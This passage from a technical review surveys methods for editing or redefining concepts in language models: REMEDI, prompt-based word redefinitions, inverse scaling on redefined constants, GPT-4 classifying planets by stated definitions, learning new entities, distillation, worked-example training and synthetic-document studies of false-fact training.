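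REMEDI's edits seem to damage other information about the edited concept. In the noun experiment, the vector REMEDI adds is substantially larger than the concept's own state, so the new feature may obscure much of the rest of that state. On facts from CounterFact, REMEDI made the model prefer the new answer in 98.2% of cases, compared with 80.2% when the prompt stated the new fact, but the text the model then wrote about the subject was less like its original description. After an edit that changed Wiener schnitzel's origin to Japan, GPT-J described it as a Japanese anime series.

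REMEDI is now mainly of historical interest as a way to control a model. Hernandez and colleagues noted in 2023 that most of their example prompts already worked in GPT-4 without it. The noun experiment also measures only the probabilities of features, so it does not test category membership, such as whether a metal olive is still a fruit.

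## Giving the new definition in the prompt or in training text

In-context editing puts the new definition and the question in the same text, yet the models in ConceptEdit and RelEdit kept nearly all of a concept's old members. Another option is to train the model on text that states or uses the new definition, without choosing which weights to change. Researchers outside concept editing have tried both methods, sometimes with words that already had a meaning and sometimes with names new to the model. Comparing the results for existing words and new names gives some idea of how much of the failure comes from the old meaning.

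### One word in place of another

Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, redefined single words in the prompt of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-weight model trained to follow instructions. They paired each of 30 words (10 nouns, 10 verbs and 10 adjectives) with every other word in both directions, giving 870 ordered pairs. For example, they instructed the model to interpret "letter" as if it were "mouse". They then had it continue a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray" and measured the probability it gave to each of the two words.

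Averaged over all pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the natural word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%. The model did not swap the two words in unrelated sentences, such as one about mailing something in an envelope, although mentioning a word in the prompt made it somewhat more probable there.

Goworek and Dubossarsky then put one more sentence between the instruction and the sentence to be completed. It uses one of the two words, but nothing in the prompt presents it as evidence about the redefinition. Without any instruction, the extra sentence did very little: "The letter eats crumbs" raised the probability of "mouse" in the cat sentence by 5 points and left "letter" almost unchanged. After an instruction, the effect depended on how the two fitted together:

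| Condition | Instruction | Later sentence | Effect on the instruction | "mouse" | "letter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | "letter" means "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | preserved | 0 | +15 to +16 |
| Contradicting | "mouse" means "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | reversed | −36 to −44 | +50 to +52 |
| Competing | "letter" means "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | reversed | +30 to +34 | −28 to −29 |
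| Compatible | "mouse" means "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | weakened | +5 to +7 | +1 to +2 |

The fourth column describes the main experiment. The last two columns show how much each word's probability changed, in percentage points, in a check on 56 pairs where the instruction applied "for the rest of this conversation".

In the reinforcing condition, the instruction and the sentence both use "letter" for an animal. The contradicting condition uses the same sentence, but its instruction gives "mouse" the meaning of "letter", so the sentence implies the opposite swap. The model then completed sentences much as if it had received the opposite instruction. In the competing condition, the sentence calls the animal by its old name, and the model went back to that name. In the compatible condition, the sentence shows that "mouse" still has its old meaning, which made the model less likely to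 use "mouse" for a letter but did not make it return to "letter".

The two reversals went in the same direction with every wording of the instruction that the researchers tried, but the weakening was less stable. The probability of "mouse" rose slightly with the "conversation" wording, fell by 8 to 15 points with an instruction limited to the next sentence, and hardly changed with two other wordings.

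Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge a flaw in using this task to test whether a model applies a definition. The instruction is about how to interpret a word, but the score is based on which word the model produces. Someone who has agreed to read "letter" as "mouse" can still call the animal a mouse, because the instruction does not cover the word "mouse", so returning to "mouse" in the competing condition is not a mistake. The contradicting condition is more troubling because a single sentence overturned an explicit instruction. The evidence comes from one model that answered without reasoning first, and many of the pairs cross parts of speech, such as "truth" and "run", so some of the substitutions are ungrammatical as well as odd.

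The result is somewhat relevant to ConceptEdit's prompt, where one solved example uses "publisher" in its ordinary sense even after an edit has redefined it. That matches the compatible condition, so if the effect carries over, the example should weaken the new definition without reversing it. For the other 451 concepts, the examples use unrelated words in their ordinary senses, a case Goworek and Dubossarsky did not test.

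### Redefinitions and model size

Some symbols have one fixed meaning in almost all of a model's training text. In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) redefined units of measure and physical and mathematical constants, such as the speed of light and π. In the simpler version, the prompt gives a constant a new value. If it sets π to 100, for instance, a circle of radius 2 has an area of 400, and a model that answers 12.57 has used the old value. In the harder version, the prompt gives one constant the value of another, as in "redefine π as φ", so the model has to replace one memorised number with another.

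Accuracy fell and false confidence rose as the models got larger. The prompting strategy and the answer format (free text or multiple choice) both affected the results, but neither stopped the models from falling back on memorised values.

Earlier papers had reported the same pattern as *Pitfalls of Scale*. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023), a line of Python code swaps two built-in functions, `len`, which returns the length of something, and `print`, which displays it. After the swap, a function that should print the length of `x` has to contain `len(print(x))`. The test takes real functions from GitHub and has the model choose between the original code, which the swap has broken, and a corrected version. Larger models do worse. Python's rules determine exactly what each name does after the swap, whereas the sentence "The definition of publisher is very tall building"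 is ambiguous. So at least some failures to apply a redefinition aren't caused by an ambiguous prompt.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, attributes the results on the Python task and on its own task, Redefine, to a strong prior. In this explanation, the model fails to override the ordinary meaning because that meaning is so common in its training text. If so, the problem should get worse as training goes on, and there is limited evidence that it does. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) compares eight sizes of the Pythia model at eight points during training. Performance on Redefine seems to decline during training in the two largest models, which have up to 12 billion weights.

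RelEdit's results also fit this pattern, since the larger versions of Qwen2 and Baichuan2 had lower combined scores. But model size usually varies with the amount and kind of training, and RelEdit and the three 2023 studies used models that are now small or old.

### Sorting planets by a stated definition

ConceptEdit and RelEdit require an immediate yes or no. A model might do better if it first writes an argument, because that lets it compare the thing with the definition. Allen (2023), in *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, tried this with GPT-4. Conceptual engineering is the branch of philosophy that designs and revises concepts, and one of its standard examples is the 2006 redefinition of "planet". Allen took from the philosopher Jennifer Nado the idea that a concept is a procedure for sorting things into members and non-members. His set-up also resembles a 1955 thought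 experiment by Rudolf Carnap, in which an investigator gives a robot a definition and a description of an individual and asks whether the individual fits the definition.

The procedure has two steps:

1. The prompt contains the concept's name and definition, the name of an entity and a summary from its Wikipedia page. It asks for an argument that the entity belongs to the concept, using only the information in the definition.
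2. A second prompt adds the argument and asks for a one-word answer, "positive" or "negative". If there is too little information to be sure, the model should answer "negative".

For "planet", Allen drew 50 entries that Wikidata lists as planets and 50 other objects too small to be stars. For "woman", he drew 50 people listed as female or as trans women, and 50 listed as male, non-binary or trans men. He tested three definitions of each. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with Wikidata, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

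| Concept | Definition | Kappa | Members rejected, of 50 | Non-members accepted, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | *Oxford English Dictionary* | 0.92 | 1 | 3 |
| | IAU draft, 16 August 2006 | 0.94 | 1 | 2 |
| | IAU final, 24 August 2006 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| Woman | *Oxford English Dictionary* | 0.92 | 2 | 2 |
| | Sally Haslanger | 0.94 | 2 | 1 |
| | Homosaurus, an LGBTQ+ vocabulary | 0.96 | 0 | 2 |

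These scores are far better than anything in ConceptEdit, but they measure agreement with Wikidata's categories, not whether the model applied the definition in the prompt. The final IAU definition requires a planet to orbit the Sun, and only eight known bodies meet all its conditions, so at most eight of the 50 listed planets fit it. The rest must be mainly planets of other stars. GPT-4 accepted 49 of the 50, so at least 41 of its answers contradict the definition's wording. A model that followed the wording exactly would have had a kappa of at most 0.16.

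GPT-4 did not interpret "Sun" in the IAU definition consistently. Its answers can be defended by taking the word to mean "the body's star", as a sensible reader might, since the IAU wrote the definition for the Solar System and Allen calls its use of "Sun" problematic. But the one listed planet that GPT-4 rejected is a brown dwarf, an object between a planet and a star in mass, and GPT-4 argued partly that nothing shows it orbits the Sun. GPT-4 also rejected the brown dwarf under the two definitions that allow planets around other stars. It therefore cited the condition about the Sun against an object it was rejecting anyway, but did not reject at least 41 others for failing that condition.

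GPT-4's answers about non-members give slight evidence that the definitions affected its judgments. It wrongly accepted three objects beyond Neptune under the dictionary definition, two under the draft and one under the final version, which adds the condition about clearing the neighbourhood. But differences of one object are too small to rely on, and Allen judged that the one wrong answer under the final version went against GPT-4's own argument.

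Haslanger's definition of "woman" is a sharper test in principle because it departs from ordinary usage. It defines women by a subordinate social position that others assign to them based on perceived female bodily features. GPT-4 accepted 48 of the 50 people whom Wikidata lists as female or as trans women, even though a short Wikipedia summary will seldom mention subordination and the prompt called for "negative" in case of doubt. GPT-4 could have reasoned, as Haslanger does, that this position is widespread in existing societies, or it could have used the everyday category. The scores would look the same either way.

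Allen wanted to find problems in definitions and in the data, and the written arguments helped with that. He judged that, for five of the six definitions, at least half of the errors came from the database. Testing whether GPT-4 applies a new definition would require cases where the definition and ordinary usage disagree, with the answers graded against the definition.

### Definitions of new things

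Training text allows a cleaner experiment because it can define something the model has never encountered. In *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023) taught models about television shows, natural disasters and invented people. For each entity, they gave an editing method one definition sentence, then tested whether the model could fill gaps in other sentences about the same entity.

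Their smaller test set, Entity Inferences, has 170 questions about 85 entities, each with a list of possible answers. Some questions ask for what the definition states, such as the genre of a show. Others need common sense, for example that people watch a television show and do not eat it. One item defines *Dracula* as a horror serial and asks how it makes the viewer feel, with "scared" as the right answer and "athletic" among the wrong ones. These are the percentages of correct answers:

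| Model | Before | Fine-tuning, all weights | Fine-tuning, last layer | MEND | ROME | Definition in the prompt | Wrong definition in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (1.3 billion weights) | 34.1 | 57.7 | 48.8 | 41.8 | – | 60.0 | 27.7 |
| T5-large (770 million) | 42.9 | 64.7 | 52.9 | 43.5 | – | 73.5 | 42.4 |
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion) | 32.9 | 62.9 | 46.5 | – | 54.3 | 64.1 | 26.5 |

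Fine-tuning all the weights works nearly as well as putting the definition in the prompt on two of the three models, but it lowers accuracy on questions about other entities, from 34.1% to 18.3% for GPT-Neo and from 32.9% to 24.1% for GPT2-XL. Putting the definition in the prompt doesn't affect those questions, because the definition is left out when the question is about something else. The results in the last column rule out the possibility that just any definition would have helped.

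The larger set has 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia with a phrase missing, such as one about the likely effects of Brexit on migration. The score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, so lower is better. GPT-Neo started at 38.8. Fine-tuning lowered this to 36.8, MEND raised it to 48.6, and putting the definition in the prompt lowered it to 22.5. Onoe and colleagues left ROME out of their results because its perplexities were above 100. They explain that ROME needs a subject, a relation and an object, and a general definition doesn't have that form.

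More passes over the definition during fine-tuning made the model worse at predicting both the missing phrases and sentences about other entities.

Much of the gain from editing comes from repeating words in the definition. On 152 sentences whose missing phrase also occurs in the definition, fine-tuning lowered GPT-Neo's perplexity from 21.1 to 12.1. It helped little when the missing phrase was not in the definition. Entity Inferences is easier partly because the definition contains the answer to 92 of its 170 questions.

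This is very like what happens to "publisher", where a model learns to produce the words of the definition and doesn't learn to use it. But here the models had little or no old definition to fall back on. An old meaning can therefore be only part of the explanation for failed edits, at least in small models. (The entities were not all quite new. Brexit was a common word before 2020, *Dracula* shares its name with a famous novel, and GPT-Neo learned from text collected in 2020, when some of the entities already existed.)

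Definitions in the prompt, however, worked far better for new things than for redefined ones. A definition helped GPT-Neo, a model smaller than any in ConceptEdit, complete sentences that shared few words with the definition. In RelEdit, putting a new definition in Mistral's prompt removed almost none of a category's old members. The two tests measure different things, but their results are consistent with the old meaning being the main obstacle when the definition is in the prompt.

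### Copying the effect of a prompt into the weights

If a definition works better in the prompt than in training, one can try to train the model to behave as though the definition were in its prompt. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) sets out a procedure for this:

1. A language model receives the definition of an entity and writes a number of continuations that mention the entity.
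2. The original model processes each continuation with the definition in front of it. Its probabilities for every next token serve as the teacher's.
3. A copy of the model, the student, processes the same continuation without the definition.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, on the tokens that come after the entity's name.

For a continuation $c$ in which the entity's name ends at token $\ell$, training minimises

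$$\frac{1}{|c| - \ell}\sum_{j=\ell+1}^{|c|} D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}, j}\ \|\ P_{\text{student}, j}\big)$$

where $|c|$ is the number of tokens and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the student's probabilities at token $j$ are from the teacher's. When the sum is zero, the student predicts the rest of each sentence just as the teacher does with the definition to hand.

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the definition, while distillation teaches it how the definition changes its predictions in other sentences, which is closer to what ConceptEdit and RelEdit test. But the student can only learn what the teacher does. If the teacher keeps the category's old members despite the definition in its prompt, as Mistral did in RelEdit, a student that copied it perfectly would keep them too.

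### Training on worked cases

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, had a model write its own exercises. They made up 75 items of news in five fields, with five multiple-choice questions on the consequences of each. The mathematical items are definitions. One of them introduces "addiplication":

$$\text{addiplication}(x, y) = (x + y) \cdot y$$

A question then asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is $(3 + 4) \cdot 4 = 28$. The wrong options include 12, the ordinary product. A model can recite this definition and still fail to compute with it, and the questions distinguish these two abilities.

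The experiments used the Qwen2.5 family, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. With the news in the prompt, models of 3 billion weights and more answered most questions correctly. After simple fine-tuning, in which the model learns to state the news when someone asks about the topic, they did poorly. Park and colleagues compared three richer kinds of training text, all written by the model itself with the news in its prompt:

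- paraphrases of the news;
- implications, in which the model works out what follows from it;
- questions and answers, where the model first writes questions about the news and then answers them in a separate conversation that contains the news.

The training text included 1,024 conversations for each news item. Training on questions and answers worked best. In mathematics and coding, the larger models trained this way were nearly as accurate as they were with the news in the prompt. The gains were smaller in the other fields, which cover discoveries, records and political events. Training on paraphrases did little for the 14-billion-parameter model. This fits ConceptEdit's finding that a model can restate a definition in many forms without applying it.

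The method's success depends on the exercises as well as the learner. Park and colleagues trained each model on exercises written by models of every other size, and training succeeded only when both the writer and the learner were good enough. Strong models trained on weaker models' exercises could still outperform the models that wrote them.

The order of the text also mattered. When each training row began with the news and continued with a question and its answer, models of every size learned almost nothing. Park and colleagues call this contextual shadowing. They attribute it to the news making the answer easy to predict, which leaves little to learn from the answer. For example, if a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.25 without the definition and 0.95 with it, the training loss, $-\log P$, is 1.39 without the definition and 0.05 with it. The gradient at the model's output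 is proportional to $1 - P$, so it is fifteen times smaller when the definition is present.

Textbooks usually define a term and then use it. If contextual shadowing also occurs in ordinary training, a chapter that opens by redefining "planet" would teach a model little about how to apply the definition, because the definition is still in the context when the examples appear. Separate texts that use the word in its new sense without defining it should teach more. Park and colleagues raise this concern about scientific papers and textbooks but did not test it on either.

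With 75 questions in each field, a single answer is worth 1.3 percentage points, so small differences between methods mean little. The more serious limit for concept editing is that the news was meant to be plausible and not to contradict what the models had learned. For example, "addiplication" had no meaning before. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these tasks but worse on redefined constants. The most likely reason is that the new terms had no old meaning, though the tests differ in other ways too.

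The nearest equivalent for an existing word is the handful of extra edits about football players that Niu and colleagues added to their new definition of "island". Park and colleagues used a few hundred times as many worked examples per item. Training a model on a thousand questions and answers that apply the new definition of "island" to Saba, footballers and space stations would show whether that much practice replaces the old meaning.

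### Reach, persistence and interference

Models apply a new definition more widely when it is in the prompt than when it is in training text. In Onoe and colleagues' data, a definition in the prompt helped models infer consequences that shared no wording with it, and fine-tuning on the definition mostly did not. Adding worked examples to the training text closes much of the gap for definitions that give a rule for calculating the answer, such as addiplication. Category membership is harder to reduce to a rule. To decide whether something is a publisher, for example, a model has to recall facts about it and compare them with the definition. Park and colleagues' weaker results on events and discoveries may therefore be a better guide to concepts than their results on mathematics.

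A new definition lasts longer when it is given in training than in a prompt, and not only because a prompt eventually ends. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares the two routes using false facts. For the training route, the researchers trained each of 25 models on 10,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated one false fact as true. For the prompt route, they trained a model on 200 to 500 documents for each of many facts, with the relevant fact in a marked block of the prompt and no training on the block itself. They wanted the model to learn to accept whatever fact the block contains, and to learn little about any particular fact. Contextual shadowing should have this effect.

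The second kind of training worked better than putting the fact in an untrained model's prompt. But when a user kept pushing back over several turns, the belief gave way more easily than one trained in with documents. The facts were not definitions, but the result suggests that a user who objected, "Surely Pluto is a planet", could more easily talk a model out of a definition in its prompt than out of one in its weights. Goworek and Dubossarsky's model stopped following an instruction after a single sentence that used the words in a way that conflicted with it.

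How well training text works depends on what it contains. *Believe It or Not* (2025), also about false facts, reports experiments on what makes synthetic documents effective. The researchers began with poor documents, which contradicted one another, mentioned the fact only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had the language model Claude revise the documents to improve one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with one another and stating the fact clearly and directly helped a great deal. Making them more realistic or having them cite people and institutions that seemed more credible helped much less.

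Consistency is hard to achieve for a common word. If a false fact concerns a single event, few real documents discuss that event, and synthetic ones can easily outnumber them. But "publisher" occurs in its ordinary sense throughout a model's training text, and any later training on ordinary text would add more examples of that sense. A new definition in the weights might therefore fade, even if the model keeps to it when a user argues against it. One could test this by teaching a model the new definition, continuing to train it on ordinary text and measuring Instance Change at intervals.

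The two routes can also interfere with each other. In many of their runs, Park and colleagues found that as a model got better at answering from its weights, it got worse at the same questions with the news in its prompt. They call this the curse of overexposure. Longer training often removed the effect, and not every run showed it, so its cause is unclear. The effect could make it harder to keep a model up to date, because when training teaches a fact imperfectly, people usually put the fact in the prompt as well.
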